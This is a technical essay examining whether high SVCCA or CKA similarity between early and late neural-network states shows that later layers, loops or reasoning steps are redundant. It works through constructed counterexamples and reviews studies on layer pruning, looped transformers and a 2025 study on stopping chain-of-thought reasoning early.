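A high score is evidence of shared linear information only if it is well above chance and isn't simply due to the question or the architecture. The architecture can contribute a lot to the score. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang found that 14 language models were more similar to one another with random weights (an average CKA of 0.864) than after training (0.612).

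Even a real match can be between a feature and its inverse. Canonical correlations have no sign, because CCA can always multiply a weighted sum by −1. If a late state contains an early feature exactly inverted, SVCCA counts this as a perfect match.

Such inversions do occur. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After that, the probe tended to classify true answers as false and false ones as true. In a long conversation about whether the model was conscious, even a probe trained to withstand this trick gave inverted readings for questions on that topic, though its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the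 same.

### The answer can lie outside what the states share

Suppose that each problem gives two yes/no facts and asks whether they agree. Let u₁ stand for the first fact, u₂ for the second and u₃ for whether they agree. The three lists in the earlier worked example fit this description, since each entry of u₃ is twice the product of the matching entries of u₁ and u₂. Now let the early state contain only the facts, and let the late state add the answer at a small scale:

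X = (10u₁, 10u₂)

Y = (10u₁, 10u₂, 0.5u₃)

A linear probe can predict the answer from the late state without error. In the early state, neither neuron correlates with u₃, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives both a weight of zero and does no better than chance.

The similarity scores don't reflect this difference. The late directions have variances of 100, 100 and 0.25, so u₃ accounts for 0.25/200.25, or 0.125%, of the total. The first two directions account for 99.875%, so a 99% variance threshold drops u₃. This leaves the same two directions in both matrices, and SVCCA gives a score of 1.

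Keeping u₃ doesn't change the score, because the early subspace lies inside the late one and SVCCA averages over the smaller space. The score would still be 1 if the third neuron were 10u₃, which would make it as large as the others.

CKA includes u₃ in its calculation but gives it almost no weight:

CKA = 20,000 / (√20,000 × √20,000.0625) = 0.999998

It would fall to 0.82 if the third neuron were 10u₃, so CKA can reveal a new feature, but only a large one.

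SVCCA can be high even when the late state doesn't contain the whole early state. If each state keeps 300 directions and 299 of them match perfectly, the score is at least 299/300, or about 0.997, even if the remaining late direction encodes the network's answer and the remaining early direction is noise.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain why one missing answer has so little effect. Let *z* be a list of target values, one per problem, and let K_X z and K_Y z be the best linear readouts of that target from the two states, given some penalty on the readout. The agreement between the readouts is their dot product,

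zᵀ K_X K_Y z.

Harvey and colleagues prove that linear CKA is the average of this agreement over random, uncorrelated targets, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a different penalty, the same average gives the mean squared canonical correlation for states of equal dimension. In the example, the agreement is high for u₁ and u₂ but zero for u₃, because K_X u₃ = 0. The average can therefore be high even when the agreement is zero on the one target that matters.

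*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if permitted maps can turn each state into the other without loss, the two states are equally useful for every task determined by the input. Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image networks. As mutual reconstruction approached perfection, it became almost certain that one layer could replace the other with at least 95% of the original accuracy. The theorem does not contradict the example, because it requires perfect reconstruction. In the example, a linear map from the early state reconstructs 99.875% of the late state's variance, and the answer is in the remaining 0.125%.

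*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports the same problem with real recordings of brain activity. The researchers adjusted artificial data until it scored as highly similar to the recordings. Scores near 1, particularly on CKA, did not guarantee that the artificial data contained the task information in the recordings.

### Both states can contain the answer and still score low

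The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Let both states contain the answer u₃ at the same scale, and let the late state add two large features, u₄ and u₅, that are unrelated to anything in the early state:

X = (u₁, u₃)

Y = (u₁, u₃, 20u₄, 20u₅)

The two new features hold 800/802 of the late state's variance, or 99.75%. The variance cut keeps only these two, and neither correlates with the early state, so SVCCA gives 0 even though the late state contains an exact copy of the early one.

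| | Answer only in the late state | Answer in both states |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999998 | 0.0025 |
| Late variance predicted from the early state | 99.875% | 0.25% |
| Linear probe on the early state | guesses | always right |
| Linear probe on the late state | always right | always right |

Almudévar and Ortega often found that one layer of an image network could stand in for another despite low similarity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that deep linear networks computing the same function can have very different patterns of similarity between examples, unless something forces them into one particular solution. A low score between early and late states is therefore not evidence against informational redundancy.

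### Variance is a poor guide to importance

The examples matter because experiments with known features suggest that networks often don't give important features much variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last layer computed each output from a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.

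Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over half of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. When the 2024 study kept only the two highest-variance directions, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until the study kept at least four directions. The network still used the hard feature despite its small variance. Shifting the activations along that feature's direction reversed the network's output for it, and this took a smaller shift than for the easy feature.

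Learning order explains part of the bias, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between it and the easy feature but didn't close it. Position also matters, as earlier results generally accounted for more variance than later ones in transformers that output several results in sequence. The bias doesn't always favour simple features, however. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn.

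These biases can make comparisons between networks misleading. In the 2024 study, two networks that had both learned hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. The 2025 paper argues that a better measure alone may not solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance would give noise equal weight, and in the small network only two dimensions were relevant to the output. SVCCA is susceptible to both problems because it uses variance to choose which directions to keep and then weights them equally.

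Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) in effect applied SVCCA's truncation step to the final layer of GPT-2 and computed the model's predictions from the result. Keeping only 32 directions, which held 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Removing the variation along the two highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the variance, was harmless. Quemy also shifted the final state by a small fixed distance, and shifts along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as shifts in random directions.

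In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction accounted for 99% of the variance, so the usual SVCCA rule would reduce each state from 3,584 numbers to one. In Pythia-70m, by contrast, variance was spread widely, and the high-variance directions were roughly the ones that mattered. In the larger Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found one direction with about 93% of the variance in several middle layers. In the last layer, the top direction's share was 64% before the final normalisation and 6% after it. These figures come from tokens throughout ordinary text, so states taken at the same token in every problem may be less dominated by one direction.

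Important information can also account for little of the variance in a state with no dominant direction. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear probe could tell which of two rounds of fine-tuning had introduced a piece of information to a language model. The two groups overlapped completely along the two highest-variance directions, and the first ten directions together held less than 30% of the variance. A 99% variance cutoff might well keep this signal, but the signal would then be one direction among many in the average.

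### Similar states, different answers

Usama and Chang tested whether similar states go with similar reasoning. They gave the 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the states at the last token of the prompt:

| | CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 models solved | 0.897 | 0.847 |
| Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 | 0.793 |

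So the models were more alike on the problems they mostly failed. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they agreed (0.906). Mathematics was the exception, with a lower CKA on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly.

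Sample size may explain part of the SVCCA gap between the 201 hard problems and the 224 easy ones. If each matrix kept 100 directions, the chance levels would be about 0.64 for hard problems and 0.60 for easy ones, a difference of 0.04 compared with the observed 0.05. But nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645 versus 0.584), and its chance level depends much less on such small differences in sample size, so the finding probably isn't just an artefact.

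The conclusion about reasoning is less direct, because Usama and Chang inferred it from the models' answers and layers without examining any reasoning steps. They also compared different models with one another rather than early and late states of the same model. Average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. The results still show that high similarity at one point in the computation can coexist with different answers.

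### From an early answer to unnecessary computation

Even if the early state contains the answer, the model may not be able to use it in that form. In the first example, a probe that can multiply could read u₃ from the early state, but an output layer that takes only weighted sums can't produce the answer until a layer before it has done the multiplication.

Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing a model's state along one direction could have very different effects early and late in a conversation. An answer that is encoded along the right direction at an early point may therefore not influence the output as it would later.

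Some readable information may have almost no influence. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, then removed the relevant directions from its hidden states. This changed only 1.5% of answers in a first test, on the five problems that all the models had solved, and 5.5% in a larger test. However, the probes were weak, so removing the directions they relied on could be expected to change little. When applied to a different model from the one they were trained on, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

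### The best case for redundancy

The inference is much stronger when both states are also compared with the answer. Raghu and colleagues did something similar for image networks, measuring how strongly each layer correlated with the network's output score for a single class, such as fire trucks. For arithmetic problems, a researcher could use ten columns that mark the correct digit and check whether the early and late states correlate equally strongly with them. Both correlations should be well above those for shuffled answers.

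The next step is to test whether the late state adds anything. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a method that estimates

I_V(late → answer | early) = H_V(answer | early) − H_V(answer | early, late),

where H_V is again the lowest average surprise that the permitted probes can reach. One probe gets the early state with zeros in place of the late one, and another gets both states. The difference between their losses on new problems is the information that only the late state provides. In the two constructed examples, with equally many yes and no answers, a linear probe gains one bit when SVCCA is 1 and nothing when SVCCA is 0.

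Comparing the accuracy of separate early and late probes is less reliable. Both probes could be right on 80% of problems but fail on different ones, in which case the late state adds information.

A gain near zero is informative only if the early probe is already accurate, because a probe too weak to extract the answer from either state would also show no gain. Repeating the test with a non-linear probe is also worthwhile. If the early probe is accurate, the late state adds nothing, and the similarity score is far above chance, there is a good case for informational redundancy on those problems and for that kind of probe. The high score also makes it less likely that the later computation adds large features unrelated to the answer. Testing whether the model could do without that computation still requires experiments that delete layers or reasoning steps.

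## Early and late layers

Neighbouring layers of a deep network are usually very similar. Researchers have deleted many such layers from language models with little loss on multiple-choice tests, but the same deletions often ruin multi-step arithmetic.

### The first SVCCA experiments

Raghu and colleagues reported four findings about the layers of image networks. They tested three by changing a network and only observed the other, which concerns skip connections. These connections add a block's input to its output, much as the residual stream does in a transformer. In a network with these connections, their chart of SVCCA scores between all pairs of layers had stripes of high similarity, because the connections carry earlier activations forward. They did not delete any of the similar layers.

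In the first intervention, described earlier, 25 directions did nearly as well as the layer's 512 neurons. The directions came from comparing the layer with its counterpart in a second network, and the network was not retrained afterwards. Most of the layer's 512 dimensions were therefore unnecessary for classifying those images. The layer may still have been necessary, since it produced the 25 directions.

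They then used such directions to make networks smaller. If P is the matrix that projects a layer's output x onto the best *k* of its *n* directions, the next layer can compute

(WPᵀ)(Px) instead of Wx,

which cuts the number of weights and the computation to roughly *k*/*n*. They compressed the last five layers of one network to 0.35 of their original size, one after another, with hardly any loss of accuracy. This worked better when they chose the directions by comparing each layer with the network's output scores than when they compared it with a second network. Similarity to the answer was apparently a better guide to what they could cut than similarity to other activations.

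The last intervention, Freeze Training, was based on the finding that layers near the input reach their final form first. Raghu and colleagues stopped updating these layers partway through training. In a plain network with *L* layers, they froze layer *i* after a fraction *i*/*L* of the training time. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. The schedule was fixed in advance, not based on any layer's SVCCA score. The frozen layers still processed every image, so only their further training was redundant.

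### Why neighbouring layers look alike

In *TGO-II*, the second part of the Transformer Geometry Observatory project, Kapil and Upla (2026) compared the layers of a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. At the end of training, neighbouring layers were highly similar on both SVCCA and CKA. Similarity was lowest between layers 4 and 5 and consistently high from layer 6 to layer 12. The average similarity across all pairs of layers fell sharply early in training and then levelled off, so the layers were most alike before they had learned much. Other vision transformers may behave differently. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reviews studies in which the pattern of similarity varied with a model's design, training method and size.

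Kapil and Upla don't report the score that unrelated layers would get by chance, and it could be substantial. They used 1,000 images, and each hidden state in this kind of model has 384 numbers. If SVCCA kept all 384 directions, unrelated layers would score about 0.55. Kapil and Upla also didn't test for redundancy by removing layers. Another of their measurements suggests that the similar layers were still changing the states. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the states vary locally, peaked at layer 8 and dropped substantially after layer 10, all within the range where neighbouring layers scored high.

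A toy model shows how a residual stream can make neighbours similar even when every layer does necessary work. Suppose that a hidden state starts with one yes/no feature, written as +1 or −1 in its first position, and zeros everywhere else. Each layer works out one new, unrelated yes/no feature and writes it in the next empty position. The input to layer *l* then has *l* nonzero entries, and the output has the same entries plus one more. The cosine between them is

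*l* / (√*l* × √(*l* + 1)) = √(*l*/(*l* + 1)).

| Layer | Size of its addition, relative to its input | Cosine of input and output | SVCCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1 |

(Linear CKA equals the cosine in this example. SVCCA is always 1 because the input's subspace lies inside the output's.)

Each layer contributes exactly one feature, but later layers look increasingly redundant. If layer 32 is the last layer and writes the answer, deleting it reduces the model's accuracy to chance, even though the layer's input and output have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

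Before training, real transformers are somewhat like the toy model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain that all layers' outputs then have the same expected size because each layer normalises its input. The running total grows, so later layers change its direction less. A high cosine late in the stack is therefore weak evidence that a layer contributes less than an equal share. For instance, *CURing Large Models* (2025) measured an angular distance of 0.0868 between layers 24 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. If the angle is divided by π, as is usual, that is a cosine of about 0.96. But layer 25 of the toy model turns the state by only 0.063, so the real layer turned it more than an equal share would.

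### Blocks of similar layers in oversized networks

Long runs of similar layers can also occur because a network is large relative to its training data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* used CKA to compare all pairs of layers in image networks of different sizes. In very deep or very wide networks, many consecutive layers were highly similar, mostly in the later part of the network. The paper calls this a block structure. Skip connections can't be the whole explanation, because the blocks also appeared in networks without them. With less training data, blocks appeared in networks that were otherwise too narrow to have them.

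In these layers, a single direction accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. CKA gives such a direction nearly all the weight. After the researchers removed that direction from the activations, the block nearly disappeared from the chart.

Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to a small group of images that shared some simple visual property. The group could differ between networks trained from different random starts, and it kept changing during training long after the block had appeared. Such a block is therefore an example of how outliers can raise CKA.

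Even so, some of these layers could be removed. The earlier study deleted pieces of the network one at a time, working backwards within each stage, and accuracy hardly changed as long as the deleted pieces belonged to the block. Kornblith and colleagues had found a similar case in a network eight times as deep as their basic one. More than half of its layers closely resembled the last layer, and probe accuracy on those layers was consistent with this. Similarity, probes and deletion can therefore give consistent results when a network is much larger than its task requires.

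### Removing layers from language models

Two papers in 2024 used similarity to decide which layers of a language model to delete. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of *n* consecutive layers that changed the hidden state least. They measured the change by the angular distance

d = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ),

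where x is the last token's state before the block and y its state after, and averaged it over many texts. Then they deleted the block, connected the layers on either side, and in most tests "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. Their reasoning was that if the state changes slowly, the layer after the gap receives nearly the input it expects. They expected deletions near the start to do more harm, because every later layer then receives altered input.

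On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then fell to the level of guessing:

| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer separately by its Block Influence and deleted the layers with the lowest scores. Block Influence is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output over all tokens. Removing 10 of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 55.0% to 52.2%, although the paper's results table gives 54.7%.

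Both measures suit this purpose better than SVCCA because they detect rotations, which the remaining layers can't adjust to without retraining. But both ignore changes in length, as *FinerCut* (2024) points out for angular distance. A layer that doubled the length of every state would appear to do nothing, although each later addition would then be half as large relative to the state.

Choosing layers by similarity can also have little advantage over simply choosing the deepest ones. Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, the models quickly became useless, but with healing they did almost as well as those pruned by similarity. *CURing Large Models* likewise found that choosing the last layers for compression was only slightly worse than choosing by angular distance. The final layer is harder to remove. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama-2-7B,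 perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37, mostly because of the loss of its feed-forward part.

Gromov and colleagues argue that healing, the further training done after layers are deleted, repairs the mismatch where the layers were cut and doesn't add knowledge. But this training can also teach the remaining layers to compute some of what the deleted layers computed. Good performance after healing is therefore weaker evidence than good performance without it that the deleted layers were redundant in the original model.

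Whether a layer counts as removable also depends on the test. Men and colleagues removed 5 of 32 layers from a compressed copy of Llama-2-7B without healing. Its MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17%, while its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42. When they removed about 27% of the ordinary version, MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which the objective used to select layers changed which ones looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models.

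### Multiple choice and multi-step reasoning

Gromov and colleagues already noticed that some abilities were more fragile than others. Any amount of pruning lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy also fell immediately on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, so the format of the test can't explain everything. MMLU accuracy stayed flat for a while even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, which they took as evidence that long outputs weren't the problem. This is weak evidence because written reasoning didn't help even the unpruned model, which scored only about 43% with it and 69% without it.

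Later tests separate the two abilities more cleanly. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses questions that a model could answer both freely and from a list of options before pruning. After pruning, models often failed to produce the answer but still picked it from the list. Because the questions were the same, differences in difficulty or subject can't explain the gap. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that removing eight attention or feed-forward parts from Mistral barely changed its performance on multiple choice and retrieval, but its performance on generative tasks collapsed.

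Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether retraining could repair the damage. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained what was left on answers written by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B recovered to nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tests, but only to 63.4% on generative ones. They then retrained all the weights of three pruned models specifically on GSM8K problems:

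| Model | GSM8K before pruning | Best GSM8K after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Before this retraining, the pruned Llama and Qwen models solved only 0.9% and 2.1% of the problems. Even much more training may not close the gap. Minitron, a public model with half of Llama's layers, was trained on about 94 billion tokens after pruning and still reached only 49% of the original GSM8K performance. Shrestha and colleagues treat this case as only suggestive, because Minitron's makers used different methods, and they don't claim that recovery is impossible.

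One likely reason for the gap is that producing an answer is harder than choosing one. The right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just three alternatives. Errors also accumulate over a long answer. If pruning gave each token an independent 1% chance of being fatally wrong, a 100-token solution would avoid a fatal error only 37% of the time.

Pruning also damages arithmetic itself, so accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama and gave it 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only whether the model ranked the first token of the correct answer as most probable, so it didn't have to write a chain of reasoning. Removing layers near the middle still caused large drops in accuracy that matched those on GSM8K. The text often remained fluent when accuracy collapsed. Without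 layer 24, by contrast, Mistral stayed as accurate but rambled after giving a valid answer.

In these tests, some single layers could be removed with little loss, including early ones in Qwen and deep ones in Llama. Others were critical, and their positions varied by model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused large drops on GSM8K, of more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Deep layers are therefore not always redundant.

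### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues studied how layers depend on one another, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer *s*, and measured how much this changed what each later layer *l* added to the residual stream. If c_l is the normal contribution and c̄_l the contribution without layer *s*, the change is

‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖.

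Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but affected the next-token prediction just as much. Late layers therefore seem to improve the current prediction separately, without building much on one another, like the layers of the toy model, which makes them independent but not redundant.

In a second version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens and measured the effect on the later ones. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. This is consistent with the damage that pruning does to written arithmetic, because the text in this experiment was fixed, so a wrong token could not cause errors later in the solution. When a model writes its own solution, the late layers help to choose each digit, and every later step can depend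 on that digit.

The size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream also dropped sharply near the middle of the model. This ratio declines gradually in the toy model, so growth of the stream alone doesn't explain the sharp drop. Early layers often partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while late layers tended to reinforce it.

If late layers were combining intermediate results, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues compared maths problems of different difficulty, and questions that required different numbers of facts, using 20 examples at each level. The depth at which layers influenced later tokens was the same across levels. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over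 more layers.

These findings support the view that models use their depth inefficiently, but most of the layer measurements come from only ten GSM8K problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length. It found underused layers across model sizes, training methods and tasks, but acknowledges that the field needs better-validated measures of effective depth. A better-trained model might do the same work with fewer layers, but an inefficient model may still depend on all the layers it has, so an engineer can't necessarily delete any of them.

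### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so removing later computation means stopping sooner. Once the state no longer changes, stopping is certain not to affect the output, because every later loop would return the same state.

SVCCA can't identify this case, because it also gives 1 when the state has rotated. Suppose a model has to follow links around a ring of 16 nodes, moving one node ahead in each loop, and the ring is the same in every problem. The hidden state has 16 positions, with a 1 for the current node and zeros elsewhere. Every loop then rearranges the positions in the same way, which is a kind of rotation. SVCCA and CKA are both 1 between any two loops, yet stopping one loop early always gives the wrong node.

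The relative size of the change does distinguish the two cases:

‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖ / ‖h_t‖

It is 0 for a state that has stopped and √2, or about 1.41, for each step around the ring. A small value is less conclusive than zero, because small changes can add up. If the last change was 1% of the state's length and each further change is half the size of the one before, the remaining loops can move the state by at most another 1% in total. If each change is 99% of the one before, the remaining loops can move it by up to 99%.

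The earlier tokens' states must also have stopped changing, since attention draws on them, and the block must receive no other input that varies between loops. The looped models trained in *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) add a different learned vector before each loop, so a state could in principle stay the same in one loop and change in the next.

The task was a harder version of the ring problem, with a new ring in every prompt. On eight-step problems, a model with 16 loops usually advanced about one node per loop and finished by loop 12. Using probes, the researchers found no further progress after that, so the last four loops were probably unnecessary. A model with eight loops needed all of them to reach the answer. When the researchers stopped one trained copy of this model early, it generally predicted the node for that step instead of the final node.

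They also checked that the model used these intermediate states. After a given loop, they replaced the states from which the model produces its answer with those from a prompt that had the same ring but a different starting node. Two copies of the model always gave the other prompt's answer when the states were replaced after the second loop or later, and a third copy did so from the sixth loop onwards.

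Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, tested early stopping in Huginn, which normally runs a block of four layers 32 times. They stopped looping when the size of the change in the hidden state from one loop to the next became small. The model ran 1.98 times as fast and solved 33.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 33.2% for the full 32 loops. On a harder set of 500 maths problems, it solved 14.6% with early stopping and 13.6% without. These gains may be noise, since they amount to only five or six problems on each test, but there was no sign of a loss. This is good evidence that many of Huginn's loops can be removed.

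High similarity between loops is a less reliable sign. Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, found high CKA between the loops of several models trained to allow early exit, and interpreted it as stagnation. They designed LoopFormer so that its states would continue to develop. They describe their analysis of the states as correlational, but they also ran the models with fewer loops. These are the perplexities on one collection of text, where lower is better:

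| Model | 8 loops | 4 loops | 2 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop with early exit | 11.60 | 11.66 | 12.61 |
| The same, trained to make short and long runs agree | 11.56 | 12.00 | 15.07 |
| Loop that receives the loop number as input, with early exit | 10.70 | 12.18 | 15.79 |
| LoopFormer | 10.28 | 11.12 | 14.30 |

Halving the number of loops barely raised perplexity in the simplest model, as one would expect if it had stagnated. But it raised perplexity by 1.48 in the model that receives the loop number, which belongs to the group with high CKA, and by only 0.84 in LoopFormer, whose states changed more between loops.

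## Early and late reasoning steps: the 2025 SVCCA study

Afzal and colleagues used SVCCA to compare a model's hidden states at different points in a written chain of reasoning. They concluded, roughly, that if the states at two points are similar, the model could perhaps have stopped at the first, but their own stopping experiment gives this little support.

### A precursor in recurrent networks

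Morcos and colleagues had already compared a network's states at successive points of a text, using recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single hidden state. They first tested the method on a toy network that received no input and only rotated its state at each step. Across 1,000 runs from random starting states, CCA rated every step as equivalent to the last one, while cosine and Euclidean distance did not detect the relation. CCA still detected it after they added a non-linear term with a weight of 100.

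In real language models, by contrast, states at different positions in a 20-token window had little linear similarity, except that positions late in the window resembled the last one. The last position was an arbitrary point in running text, so this late similarity probably shows only that states a few tokens apart share most of their context. Likewise, in written reasoning, the state at 90% of a chain should resemble the final state more than the state at 10% does, regardless of how much of the problem has been solved by then.

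### How the 2025 study worked

Afzal and colleagues studied whether hidden states can be used to predict whether a chain of reasoning will succeed. They gave instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B problems from three collections: Olympiad (competition mathematics), Cn-k12 (translated Chinese school exercises) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems). Each model always chose the most probable next token, so it produced exactly one chain per problem.

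Llama solved 22% of the Olympiad problems, 28% of Cn-k12 and 62.3% of AQuA. For each model and collection, the researchers selected 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, aiming for equal numbers of successes and failures. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini graded most of the answers. Paid students graded Llama's test answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91–95% of them, so the Llama results are more reliable than the others.

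The researchers cut each chain at every 10% of its tokens and recorded the hidden state of the last token before the cut. For each cut, they trained a separate probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, to predict whether the full chain would end in a correct answer. The probe predicted success, not the answer itself. These are some of its accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Dataset | 0% of the text | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
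|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| AQuA | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

With 1,000 test problems, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The changes on Olympiad and Cn-k12 fall within that margin, but the rise on AQuA exceeds it.

The accuracy of Mistral's probes rose on all three collections, from 71.8% to 75.9% on Olympiad, from 67.1% to 71.4% on Cn-k12, and from 64.7% to 80.2% on AQuA. Most of the AQuA gain came after the 90% cut, when accuracy was still 67.4%. The wording of the text may explain part of this gain, because when Mistral failed on AQuA, it often wrote that the question or its options must be wrong. BERT, which saw only the text, could probably use such remarks too, and its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 71.8%.

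Afzal and colleagues then computed SVCCA scores between Llama's layer 14 states at each cut and those at the end of the text. They present the scores in charts, without numbers. Early and late states were less similar on AQuA than on the other two collections. They thought one might expect the opposite, because AQuA has the shortest questions and chains. AQuA was also the only collection on which Llama's later states predicted success better than its early ones, so they took each result as support for the other.

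### From a success probe to stopping early

On Olympiad and Cn-k12, early states predict success about as well as late ones, and they also resemble the late ones more. Afzal and colleagues say only that the early states may therefore already contain the final answer, which would let the model give it without finishing the chain. But they conclude in their abstract that "reasoning can often stop early without loss".

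The second step of the argument is the weakest. A state can indicate that the model will fail without containing the right answer, just as a student may see at once that an exam question is on a topic they never studied. Predicting success also takes only a yes or no, while the answer to an Olympiad problem can be any number or expression.

The flat probe results are also weaker evidence than they look. At 100% of the text, the solution is complete and usually includes an answer, so a reader who could check the mathematics would be right nearly every time. The Olympiad probe was right only 75.9% of the time, so it evidently couldn't check solutions, and its failure to improve doesn't mean that the later text added nothing. BERT's accuracy on Olympiad didn't improve either (69.1% to 66.9%), although its input grew from the question alone to a finished solution.

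The choice of layer may also have made any gain in accuracy at later cuts look smaller. Afzal and colleagues seem to have picked the layer, out of 33, with the best test accuracy at 0% of the text, then used the same layer for the later cuts. Picking the highest of 33 noisy accuracies inflates the 0% figure, probably by a point or two, but not the later ones.

The agreement between the probes and SVCCA is based on three collections. If the two measures were unrelated, the collection with the largest probe gain would still have the lowest similarity one time in three. SVCCA scores for Mistral would have doubled the number of cases, but the paper reports them only for Llama.

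### What happened when the model had to stop

Afzal and colleagues tested the idea directly on 100 problems from each collection. They gave Llama the question and part of its own chain, then told it to stop computing and state the answer in two or three words if it already knew it. Human annotators compared the result with the answer from the full chain. These are the numbers out of 100:

| Dataset | Same answer as full chain, 50% cut | Same answer, 99% cut | Correct, 50% cut | Correct, 99% cut | Correct without reasoning |
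|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 40 | 81 | 37 | 59 | 38 |
| Olympiad | 28 | 57 | 22 | 33 | 19 |
| Cn-k12 | 42 | 88 | 33 | 47 | 24 |

Halfway through its reasoning, the model usually gave a different answer from the one it would have reached at the end. Similarity between early and late states did not predict how stable the answers were. AQuA had the least similar states, but its answers were about as stable as those for Cn-k12. Olympiad had the least stable answers, although its states were among the more similar.

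Stopping halfway also lowered accuracy. The full chains were correct on about 53–56% of the problems in Llama's test sets. If the same was true of these 100 problems, the loss was about 19 percentage points on AQuA, 22 on Cn-k12 and 31 on Olympiad.

The experiment may understate what the model had worked out by the halfway point. For an Olympiad chain of average length, the last 1% is only about four tokens, yet stopping there changed the answer in 43 of 100 cases. The sudden instruction must have disrupted the model, or else many of the chains had no final answer to match. Dividing the matches at 50% by the matches at 99% is one way to allow for this, and it gives 0.49 for AQuA, 0.49 for Olympiad and 0.48 for Cn-k12. On this measure the three collections were about equally stable, so SVCCA still didn't predict which answers would settle early.

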